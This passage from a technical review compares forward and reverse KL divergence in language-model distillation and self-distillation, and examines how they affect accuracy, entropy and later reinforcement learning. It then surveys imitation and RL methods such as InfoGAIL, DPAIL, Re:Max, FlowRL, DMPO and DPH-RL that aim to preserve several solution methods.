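Zhao and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B into the student Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems. They trained for 1,000 steps on traces of up to 128 or 4,096 tokens and computed each KL over the full vocabulary. They sampled three answers per problem on GSM8K and MATH500, and five on the smaller AMC23 and AIME24 benchmarks.

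Switching from forward to reverse KL raised average accuracy by 3.68 percentage points after training on 128 tokens and by 1.21 points after training on 4,096. It raised pass@k by about 0.2 points in the 128-token setting but lowered it by 1.4 points in the 4,096-token setting. On GSM8K and MATH500, reverse KL had higher average accuracy but lower pass@3 in all eight comparisons in the 4,096-token setting.

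The pattern is consistent, but the differences are small. With student-written traces and the 4B teacher, MATH500 accuracy was 47.4 per cent under reverse KL and 46.4 per cent under forward KL. Pass@3 was 60.0 per cent under reverse KL and 60.7 per cent under forward KL, a gap of about three problems in 500.

The difference in entropy was much larger. In the long setting, reverse KL drove the average entropy per token close to zero. But that student's MATH500 responses averaged 8,189 tokens, just under the 8,192-token limit, compared with 2,031 under forward KL. Text that continues long after an answer is often repetitive and easy to predict, so some of the fall in entropy may come from the extra length and not from the student losing solution methods. Forward KL also produced long responses with the 8B teacher, averaging 6,134 tokens.

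The source of the traces affected accuracy more than entropy. Student-written traces raised average accuracy by 1.80 points overall and 3.55 points in the long setting. Zucchet and Linderman ran a similar experiment with the same student and found that the direction of KL affected entropy two to three times as much as the source of the traces did. Student-written traces even raised entropy slightly. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore seems to come mainly from reverse KL, not from training on the student's own text.

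Piskorz and colleagues found no accuracy advantage for reverse KL when they distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, using two learning rates and three random seeds. Average accuracy was between 71 and 73 per cent in every forward KL setting, but ranged from 35 to 72 per cent under reverse KL. Their learning rates were 20 and 100 times that of Zhao and colleagues, which may explain much of the disagreement. The reverse KL gradient can become very large when a token is likely under the student but extremely unlikely under the teacher. Removing the limit on gradient size made reverse KL perform much worse, while forward KL stayed effective.

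The two studies' results agree more closely on repeated sampling. On Countdown with three numbers, Piskorz and colleagues found that students trained on their own traces had similar pass@1 under forward and reverse KL, but clearly higher pass@10 under forward KL.

In another test, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own traces mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with the other three combinations of KL direction and trace source switched almost entirely to Spanish. The researchers suggest that the teacher still gives reasonable probability to English after an English opening, so the student can keep reverse KL low without learning Spanish. A student could likewise fail to learn a solution method that it never starts.

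Reverse KL may work better with longer traces. When Piskorz and colleagues used solutions averaging 622 tokens instead of about 100, reverse KL on student-written traces gave the best MATH-500 accuracy, although they ran each setting only once. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports a stronger result with a 1.5-billion-parameter student already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On student-written traces, forward KL collapsed, JS was moderately stable, and reverse KL performed best on the 2024 AIME.

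But in *OPD Before RL* (2026), which also used student-written responses, forward KL gave better scores on science questions at most checkpoints and higher entropy at all of them. This comparison isolates the effect of KL direction less well, because the two versions also estimated the KL differently.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A narrower student may be a poor starting point for further training even if it is more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving each distilled student 1,000 steps of GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. In the most striking case, the students had been distilled from the 4B teacher on their own traces of up to 4,096 tokens. During GRPO, the reverse KL student's accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 45 to 36 per cent, while the forward KL student's rose from about 40 to 45 per cent.

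Those figures come from checks during training, which limited responses to 4,096 tokens. The final evaluation allowed 8,192 and gave these average accuracies before and after GRPO:

| Training length | Who wrote the traces | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Student | 4B | 34.3 → 42.8 | 42.7 → 43.5 |
| 128 | Student | 8B | 34.4 → 38.7 | 43.2 → 40.6 |
| 128 | Teacher | 4B | 37.7 → 42.8 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
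| 128 | Teacher | 8B | 38.2 → 42.3 | 43.0 → 40.2 |
| 4,096 | Student | 4B | 46.4 → 47.6 | 47.4 → 39.9 |
| 4,096 | Student | 8B | 45.7 → 37.3 | 46.8 → 36.3 |
| 4,096 | Teacher | 4B | 42.1 → 40.6 | 43.5 → 35.1 |
| 4,096 | Teacher | 8B | 41.6 → 41.6 | 43.8 → 41.6 |

In every row, the change was more favourable for the student that started with forward KL. That student finished ahead in five rows, behind in two and level in one. After short distillation, it had more room to improve because its starting accuracy was lower. After long distillation, the two students began within about two points of each other, so this explanation is much weaker.

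The result is less favorable to forward KL than the headline case suggests. With the 8B teacher and long student-written traces, both students lost more than eight points. Even in the headline case, the forward KL student gained only 1.2 points under the longer response limit.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy, since a model that gives nearly identical answers has little to explore. Low entropy could explain why a student fails to improve, but not why its accuracy falls. Response length may also have contributed. GRPO cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, and the reverse KL student's average response length in the headline case fell from 8,189 tokens to 2,993. Training may have damaged the student's reasoning while correcting the excessive length.

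Piskorz and colleagues also found that the direction of KL doesn't determine the outcome by itself. They trained students distilled on three-number Countdown for 300 steps of reinforcement learning on the four-number version. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly, then collapsed. The best final results came from students distilled on teacher-written traces, with either forward KL at the lower learning rate or reverse KL at the higher one. Both had started near zero on the four-number version.

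### Conflicting results from self-distillation

In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given extra information. Four self-distillation studies compared the two KL directions on student-generated text.

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAF, which shows the teacher an earlier attempt and feedback that led to a correct answer. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) give the teacher a short critique of the student's first mistake in a financial problem, then train on only the next 100 tokens.

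The other two studies use diffusion language models, which start with hidden tokens and reveal them over several steps. In the method of Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Self-future*, the teacher sees a random quarter of the hidden tokens from the student's finished answer. Phuong, Li and Wang (2026), in *dOPSD*, average the teacher's predictions over later steps of the student's own decoding. The table gives percentage accuracy:

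| Study | Model and test | Before training | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, LEAF | Qwen3-8B, code, maths and science | 59.4 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, LEAF | Olmo-3-7B, code, maths and science | 59.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Yu and Gorlla | GPT-OSS-20B, finance | 69.2 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.9 | 81.0 |
| Phuong and colleagues | LLaDA-8B, HumanEval (code) | 36.1 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
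| Phuong and colleagues | Dream-7B, MBPP (code) | 57.4 | 58.5 | 50.6 |

Some of these differences may be noise. Yu and Gorlla used five random seeds, and their 1.26-point gap is about one standard error. LEAF's comparison used a single seed. In LEAF, JS divergence scored 59.7 per cent on Qwen3-8B and 62.0 per cent on Olmo-3-7B, and it didn't fall consistently between the two KLs.

The diffusion results are harder to dismiss, because Phuong and colleagues found forward KL better on all four of their tests with both models. The type of model can't explain the conflict with Luo and colleagues, since both groups trained LLaDA-8B. Phuong and colleagues say mode-covering lets the student absorb everything the better-informed teacher knows, while Luo and colleagues say mode-seeking is more robust. These explanations are weak evidence for either result, because the contrast between mode-covering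 and mode-seeking could explain both outcomes after the fact.

#### Teachers with hints

If the teacher receives one of several possible hints and the student's input doesn't show which one, the student minimizes forward KL by matching the arithmetic mean of the teacher's distributions under those hints. It minimizes reverse KL by matching their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

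Suppose half the hints for the dice problem describe subtraction and half describe addition. Each hinted teacher uses its own method 89 per cent of the time, the other method 1 per cent, and the faulty hybrid 10 per cent. The ordinary average of the two teachers contains 10 per cent hybrids, but the geometric mean contains 35 per cent. The hybrid's share rises because both teachers assign it moderate probability, while each valid method gets only 1 per cent from one of them. Reverse KL can therefore favour the faulty hybrid even when the student can represent any distribution.

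Phuong and colleagues use the geometric mean to explain why showing the teacher a full reference solution lowered Dream-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 81 to 67 per cent. They present the geometric mean as a property of self-distillation in general, but it follows only from reverse KL. Their method avoids reference solutions, so this effect probably doesn't explain the results of their comparison between the two KL directions.

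In self-distillation, the teacher can also inherit the student's loss of variety. Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL collapsed the student's entropy on chemistry questions when the teacher was a moving average of the student. The hint narrows the teacher's distribution, reverse KL narrows the student's further, and the student's updates then narrow the teacher's again. Luo and colleagues kept their teacher fixed, and LEAF trained for only 20 steps, so neither was much exposed to this cycle.

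#### Capped losses

Luo and colleagues cap how much each vocabulary entry can contribute to the KL, and LEAF does the same on mathematics. An entry above the cap contributes no gradient. This may have favoured reverse KL in these two studies.

Capping forward KL can remove the pressure that makes it mode-covering. Suppose the teacher splits two openings evenly and the student splits them 90/10. Under forward KL, the neglected opening contributes 0.5 × ln 5 = 0.80, far above LEAF's cap of 0.001, so the cap removes its gradient. The remaining gradient pushes the student to use the overused opening even more. Under reverse KL, the cap removes the overused opening's gradient instead, and the remaining gradient correctly raises the neglected one.

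LEAF's results fit this explanation, since its largest losses from changing the divergence were on mathematics, the only one of its three subjects with a cap. On Olmo-3-7B, forward KL trailed by 6.6 points in mathematics, so it must have been slightly ahead on average in the other two subjects. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, removing the cap lowered reverse KL's accuracy from 81.0 to 77.0 per cent, a larger drop than the 3.1-point gap between the two directions. However, both groups took the cap from OPSD, an earlier self-distillation method that, according to Yu and Gorlla, worked best with forward KL. The cap may therefore be only part of the explanation.

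### What accuracy and pass@k miss

All four self-distillation comparisons measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether a student can use more than one method. Better accuracy under reverse KL may therefore reflect successful learning, but the student may also have lost methods.

Pass@k gives more information, but it is still only indirect evidence about the methods a student uses. After short distillation on student-written traces with the 4B teacher, Zhao and colleagues' reverse KL student reached 42.7 per cent accuracy on MATH500, and their forward KL student reached 34.3 per cent. Their pass@3 scores were almost equal, at 55.3 and 55.6 per cent respectively. On the problems that each student solved at least once, the reverse KL student was therefore right in about 77 per cent of attempts and the forward KL student in about 62 per cent. Pass@k can't show whether the reverse KL student settled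 on one reliable method per problem or used the same variety of methods with fewer slips.

Zhao and colleagues sampled both students at a temperature of 0.6, which further complicates the comparison. A lower temperature might have made the forward KL student more consistent without retraining, so testing each student at several temperatures would have been fairer.

The number of samples also affects whether an evaluation detects lost coverage. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which self-distillation was competitive with GRPO at pass@1 but worse at pass@16. Giving the teacher several correct demonstrations didn't fully restore the lost coverage. An evaluation with three or five samples could easily miss such a difference. ModeBench's pairwise diversity measure would test for lost solution methods more directly, but neither Zhao and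 colleagues nor Piskorz and colleagues used a measure like it.

### When only samples are available

Adversarial imitation usually starts with expert traces but not the expert's probabilities. Of the four objectives in distillation, only behaviour cloning can be trained directly from samples alone. The other three need more information from the teacher, so adversarial methods use a discriminator's estimates instead, which introduces errors and delays.

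Distillation students became less varied under reverse KL even when trained with exact teacher probabilities, so a more accurate discriminator wouldn't necessarily prevent narrowing in a system such as GAD, whose ideal objective is reverse KL. It would reduce errors in the reward, but reverse KL would still push the student only weakly towards a method it rarely uses.

The size of the effect may not carry over to adversarial imitation. Token-level distillation gives the student a target probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, about 150,000 of them for Qwen3. GAD's discriminator gives one score to a complete response, so the score also depends on what the student writes after an early choice. In the earlier example, the student often started addition correctly and then made mistakes. An ideal whole-response reward would push it away from addition, while token-level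 distillation would not. A student trained by adversarial imitation could therefore abandon a difficult method sooner than these experiments suggest.

The experiments also cannot identify why an adversarially trained model loses variety, because an outdated discriminator, a preference for the expert's style, and reward scaling in GRPO could each have the same effect as reverse KL. Separating these causes would require training one student with exact probabilities and another with a discriminator, both on the same teacher's samples, then counting the solution methods each student keeps.

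## Training methods that keep several solutions

Developers can try to keep several solutions by changing the policy, the examples it keeps training on, or the distribution they train it to match. MARA, by GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the target distribution by raising the reward of rare solutions. Some of these methods need a program that recognises each solution mode, while others need only the expert's traces.

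### Giving the policy a code for each method

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) assumes that the demonstrations come from several experts and that a hidden variable c determines which expert produced each one. Its policy receives the state and a code c, which is drawn at the start of each attempt and kept fixed until the end. In the earlier example of two-step solutions, where the completion couldn't depend on the opening, such a code would prevent hybrids because both steps could depend on it.

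With GAIL's reward alone, the policy can ignore the code. InfoGAIL therefore trains a classifier Q to predict the code from the behaviour, and rewards the policy when the prediction is right. This maximises a lower bound on the mutual information I(c; τ), which measures how much a trajectory τ reveals about its code:

L_I = E[ log Q(c|τ) ] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ).

With two equally likely codes, the entropy H(c) is ln 2, or 0.69. The bound L_I is at most zero if the policy ignores the code, because Q then cannot predict the code better than chance. It can reach 0.69 if each code always produces a different method. InfoGAIL subtracts a multiple of L_I from the GAIL loss, and saves computation by giving Q single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

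Li, Song and Ermon tested InfoGAIL on a point moving around a plane, with demonstrations of three circular paths. GAIL received the same codes but no reward for using them, and it drew circles without separating the three paths. InfoGAIL reproduced each path under its own code.

The information term rewards any difference that Q can detect, which is a weakness for text. A policy could use one code for terse subtraction solutions and the other for wordy ones, and reach the full 0.69 without ever using addition.

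#### Unbalanced methods

InfoGAIL also requires the proportions of the modes in advance, and in practice it assumes they are equal. Suppose the expert uses method A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. With two equally likely codes, giving each method its own code would make the policy use B half the time. To match the expert, one code could always produce A and the other could produce A 80 per cent of the time, but the mutual information between code and method would then be only 0.07 nats. The imitation and information terms therefore conflict.

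Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023) developed Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns the code's distribution during training and uses mode labels for 0.5 to 2 per cent of the data. Their main measure was normalised mutual information, which is 1 when codes and true modes correspond perfectly. Across five control tasks with unbalanced demonstrations, it averaged 0.35 for GAIL, 0.57 for InfoGAIL and 0.79 for Ess-InfoGAIL.

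Most of the gain seems to come from the labels. A version with a learned code distribution but no labels also averaged 0.57, while one with labels but without the technique for learning the distribution averaged 0.75. The measure shows only whether codes and modes correspond, not whether the policy uses each mode as often as the expert does.

Ess-InfoGAIL requires developers to fix the number of modes and label examples of each one. This is reasonable for a robot that runs forwards, runs backwards or balances, but harder for mathematics, where the number of methods varies between problems and a method such as "subtract from one" does not apply to most of them.

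### A more flexible policy

In *DPAIL* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), the policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a stretch of behaviour over many small steps. Such a policy can represent several modes without codes or labels. The training method builds on an earlier one called ASAF, whose discriminator contains the new policy:

D = π_new / ( π_new + π_old ).

Training D to separate expert traces from the old policy's traces makes π_new match the expert, so there is no separate reinforcement learning step. At the start of each round, when the two policies are equal, the gradient is half that of forward KL, as in the earlier calculation for Finn and colleagues' discriminator. Expert traces therefore directly raise the probability of a neglected method, even if the policy never samples it.

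Choi and colleagues used demonstrations with two to eight modes. Each table cell gives a performance score, followed by the entropy over the modes the policy used. "Diffusion cloning" trains a diffusion policy by behaviour cloning.

| Task | GAIL | InfoGAIL | Diffusion cloning | DPAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 directions | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.33 | 1.01 / 0.58 | 1.02 / 0.61 |
| Large maze, 5 goals | 0.94 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 1.05 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.04 |
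| AntGoal, 8 targets | 0.57 / 1.51 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.22 / 1.52 | 0.67 / 1.73 |

In the first two tasks, GAIL performed well but used almost only one mode. This is direct evidence that GAIL can collapse when the expert has several modes. The earlier comparisons of divergences on larger control tasks didn't test this. Choi and colleagues give GAIL's reward as −log(1 − D), so the log D reward doesn't appear to be responsible. But the experiment doesn't show that JS caused the collapse, because GAIL's policy was a single Gaussian and reinforcement learning could also have narrowed it.

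High entropy is a good sign only if the score is also high. On another task, which had four directions, GAIL scored 0.01 but had an entropy of 1.19 because its nearly random movements counted as varied.

Cloning with a diffusion policy kept about as much variety as DPAIL, so the flexible policy probably produces most of the coverage, and adversarial training mainly improves performance. A language model is already this flexible and may gain less, but it can compute the probability of its own traces exactly, so ASAF would work without the approximation that DPAIL needs for diffusion models. DPAIL's main drawback is that it selects actions more slowly, since each decision takes many denoising steps.

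### Practising every solution found

Re:Max, the replay method that d'Aliberti and colleagues developed alongside ModeBench, changes what the policy practises. The first time the policy finds a new solution mode for a training problem, the program stores that answer. It later trains on all the stored answers for the problem with equal weight:

L_replay = −(1/|B|) Σ_c log π(e_c) / |e_c|,

where B is the set of stored answers, e_c is the example of mode c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. The program adds this loss to the ordinary update of MaxRL. Re:Dr does the same with Dr.GRPO.

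Apart from the division by length, this is behaviour cloning on answers the policy found itself, and it minimises forward KL from the uniform distribution over the stored answers. So the push towards a stored method doesn't weaken when the policy stops sampling it, just as when cloning an expert.

Replay improved average pass@8 and average diversity over the same method without replay at all three difficulty levels. On the second level of graph colouring, replay raised the effective number of modes from 1.04 to 1.55 with Dr.GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 with MaxRL. The headline gains, 90 per cent higher pass@8 and 1.9 times as many effective modes, are larger, but they come from comparing Re:Max with Dr.GRPO and so include the effect of switching to MaxRL.

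In graph colouring, weighting the replayed modes equally recovered about 0.6 more modes per problem than replaying each mode as often as the policy had found it. Replay probably improves accuracy partly because more groups of attempts then contain both right and wrong answers, which these algorithms need in order to learn.

A KL penalty towards the starting model is a simpler alternative to replay. Averaged over three problem types, it gave lower accuracy than replay at the same diversity. But the penalty did better than replay in Python and PantryPlan, where the starting model already gave varied answers, so replay's average advantage may depend heavily on the third type.

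Re:Max adds a training update but needs no extra sampling. It mainly requires a checker that can identify each answer's mode, and it can't keep a solution that the policy never produces. It also trains repeatedly on one wording of each solution, which could make the policy's wording less varied.

### Matching a distribution instead of maximising reward

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train the policy to match a distribution in which better answers have higher probability. For a reward r, the target is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(βr), and the basic loss is

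( log Z + log π(y) − β r(y) − log π_ref(y) )²,

where a small network learns Z. When the samples come from the current policy, the expected gradient of this loss is proportional to that of reverse KL to the target. Zhu and colleagues chose reverse KL because they can sample from the policy but not from the target.

FlowRL's target is the same exponential target as in reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty, except that β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. FlowRL sets β = 15, which corresponds to a penalty weight of about 0.07. It is therefore closer to standard methods than the contrast between matching and maximising suggests, and solution methods with equal rewards would again keep the proportions they have in the reference policy.

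Zhu and colleagues divide both log-probabilities by the trace's length to keep long traces from producing very large gradients, but this changes those proportions. Suppose the reference policy is right 30 per cent of the time, with its correct answers split evenly between two methods, and one method's traces are twice as long as the other's. With the rewards held fixed, the new loss is zero when the longer method makes up about 68 per cent of the policy's answers. The loss would therefore give the longer method a larger share for a reason unrelated to correctness.

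With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4 per cent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3 for GRPO and 43.3 for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 35.6 per cent, compared with 32.5 for GRPO. But GRPO did better on AMC 2023 at both sizes. When GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of contest solutions, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. The ratings included incorrect solutions, so some of the added variety may consist of different mistakes.

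FlowRL also depends on weights that correct for samples from slightly older versions of the policy. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent.

#### Forward KL within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Mode Collapse*, 2026) designed DMPO to approximate forward KL. They argue that GRPO collapses because, without an entropy bonus, its target puts all the probability on the single best trace. But there is no single best trace when many correct traces tie for the highest reward, as they do with an ordinary checker.

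DMPO samples a group of answers and compares two distributions over that group:

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α),  q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ_j exp(φ_j),

where φ is an answer's average log-probability per token. It then adds a multiple of the mean squared difference, (1/G) Σ (p_i − q_i)², to the GRPO loss, where G is the number of answers in the group. Squared error replaces forward KL itself because the forward KL gradient can become very large when q_i is small.

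Because φ is an average over tokens, this loss barely responds to the balance between methods in long answers. Suppose a group contains seven traces by method A and one by method B, all 400 tokens long and equally rewarded, and the policy is seven times as likely to write any one of the A traces as the B trace. The target p gives each trace 0.125. Averaging over 400 tokens shrinks the log-probability gap from ln 7 to 0.005, so q already gives the B trace 0.1245 and the loss barely raises its probability. If the group contains no B trace, the loss has no direct effect on B.

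DMPO nevertheless outperformed GRPO on all three sets of tests. On ten kinds of hard optimisation problem, such as finding short routes, its solutions reached 43.9 per cent of the reference quality, compared with 40.1 for GRPO and 41.3 for the best other method. With pictures of the problems, DMPO reached 43.1 per cent and GRPO 38.4. On mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5 per cent and GRPO 42.5. These tests measure the quality of answers, not the number of methods the model uses. The matching loss may help mainly by separating good answers from bad ones. Used alone, it trained the model about as well as GRPO did, which fits this explanation.

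Li, Li and colleagues also ran FlowRL on mathematics, where it averaged 40.2 per cent, below GRPO. They used a different starting model and training set from Zhu and colleagues, so FlowRL's advantage may depend on the setting.

### Forward KL penalties and rehearsal

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual reverse KL penalty with forward KL or JS divergence. Its method, DPH-RL, first has the starting model attempt each training problem eight times. Problems the starting model nearly always solves go into a rehearsal set, along with correct answers it wrote. During training, the penalty applies only to this set, and the other problems use the ordinary reward.

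With forward KL, the penalty amounts to behaviour cloning on the model's own earlier answers, so DPH-RL can compute it from stored text without keeping the reference model in memory. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis of forward KL penalties doesn't apply directly, because DPH-RL uses the penalty and the reward on different problems.

Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries, using the Bird dataset, and tested it on both Bird and a second dataset, Spider. The table gives percentage accuracy. "Greedy" means the model always takes its most likely next token.

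| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| DPH-RL, JS, rehearsing every problem | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results. Forward KL did better on Spider, where the model had to keep abilities it wasn't being trained on. Rehearsing stored correct answers may explain much of this advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction. In the last row, too much rehearsal gave the best pass@16 of any trained model but lower greedy accuracy than GRPO on both datasets.

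Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, but it is much weaker than forward KL at recovering a lost solution. If the policy produces a stored answer a hundredth as often as the starting model did, the JS penalty pushes that answer's probability up about a fiftieth as hard as forward KL would.

Lee and colleagues tested a more direct replacement that keeps GRPO and changes only the direction of its KL penalty. Forward KL raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks from 71.4 to 72.7 per cent, but left pass@1 almost unchanged at 26.5 per cent. They argue that forward KL also preserves text that earns no reward. DPH-RL largely avoids this problem by storing only correct answers.

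The best version of SAGE keeps reverse KL but raises the reference probability at tokens where the policy is uncertain. It reached 28.4 per cent at pass@1 and 72.9 per cent at pass@256. Keywords for proof by contradiction appeared in 3.3 per cent of its correct answers to contest problems, compared with 0.8 per cent under GRPO. Keyword matching is crude, but it comes closer than pass@k to measuring a change in solution method.

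### What each method needs

| Method | Part of training it changes | Information needed beyond expert traces |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | Policy's input | Number of modes and their proportions |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | Policy's input | Number of modes, and a few labels for each |
| DPAIL | Type of policy | None |
| Re:Max | Examples practised | A checker that identifies modes |
| FlowRL, DMPO | Target distribution | A reward for each answer |
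| DPH-RL | Penalty | A checker for correct answers |

If each problem has a recorded expert answer, R-AIRL's rule, which accepts any trace that reaches that answer, could replace the checker in DPH-RL. It couldn't replace the checker in Re:Max, which has to identify the method a trace uses. A language model could group traces by method, as Ju and colleagues did to select training data, but its mistakes would then affect the policy's training.

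FlowRL and DMPO could take their rewards from a discriminator. For FlowRL, AIRL's learned score f would suit better than the discriminator's full logit, which already subtracts log π from f. If f were ideal, β were 1, and FlowRL used no reference policy or length normalisation, its target would be the expert distribution.

DPH-RL could also rehearse expert traces instead of the model's own answers. This would combine behaviour cloning on some problems with an adversarial reward on others, without needing a checker. But with only one trace per problem, the cloning could still cause the narrowing described earlier.

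### When one method is enough

Ke and colleagues argue that a learner often needs only one of the expert's modes, as in their example of the driver and the obstacle. They also expect methods like InfoGAIL to be too slow to be practical when there are many modes. Arenz and Neumann also note that averaging between modes can be dangerous. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) cites Ke and colleagues' argument as one reason for using reverse KL.

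The argument is strong for a robot whose policy is a single Gaussian. Choi and colleagues' results also support the concern about InfoGAIL, which used more modes than GAIL but had a lower average score (0.53 compared with 0.66). The argument is weaker for language models, which can usually represent several methods without blending them. Still, someone who wants one correct answer to the dice problem loses nothing if the model always uses subtraction.

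Keeping several solution methods can help when a system samples many attempts and can recognise a correct one, provided that one method succeeds on problems where another fails. Suppose each of two methods always works on half of all problems and never on the rest, and the two halves are independent. A model that always uses the same method solves 50 per cent of problems, however often it tries. A model that picks a method at random for each attempt also solves 50 per cent on its first attempt, but about 75 per cent within eight. If failures are instead random slips, equally likely with either method, eight attempts with one method do as well as eight that mix the two.

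Variety also helps when circumstances change or a user wants a choice. d'Aliberti and colleagues generated eight answers to each problem, then removed an option that the answers could use, such as an ingredient or a colour. In all five types of problem, models trained with replay were more likely than those trained without it to have at least one answer that still worked. When none did, the models trained with replay needed fewer new attempts to find one, even when the others sampled at a tuned temperature.

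Developers can get some of this variety without new training methods. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining answers from two models covers more solutions than either model alone, because different models converge on different answers. Raising the temperature can also produce more solutions, though it sometimes lowers accuracy. For a developer who can run two models, two reliable but narrow ones may be a reasonable substitute for one that keeps every method.

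Using more methods isn't always better, even when every answer is correct. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that an unusual solution can pass a checker and still be risky or expensive to carry out. Experts may use a method in only one solution in twenty for this reason. Matching the expert's proportions would keep that method rare, whereas equal replay would push the policy to use it as often as the common method.
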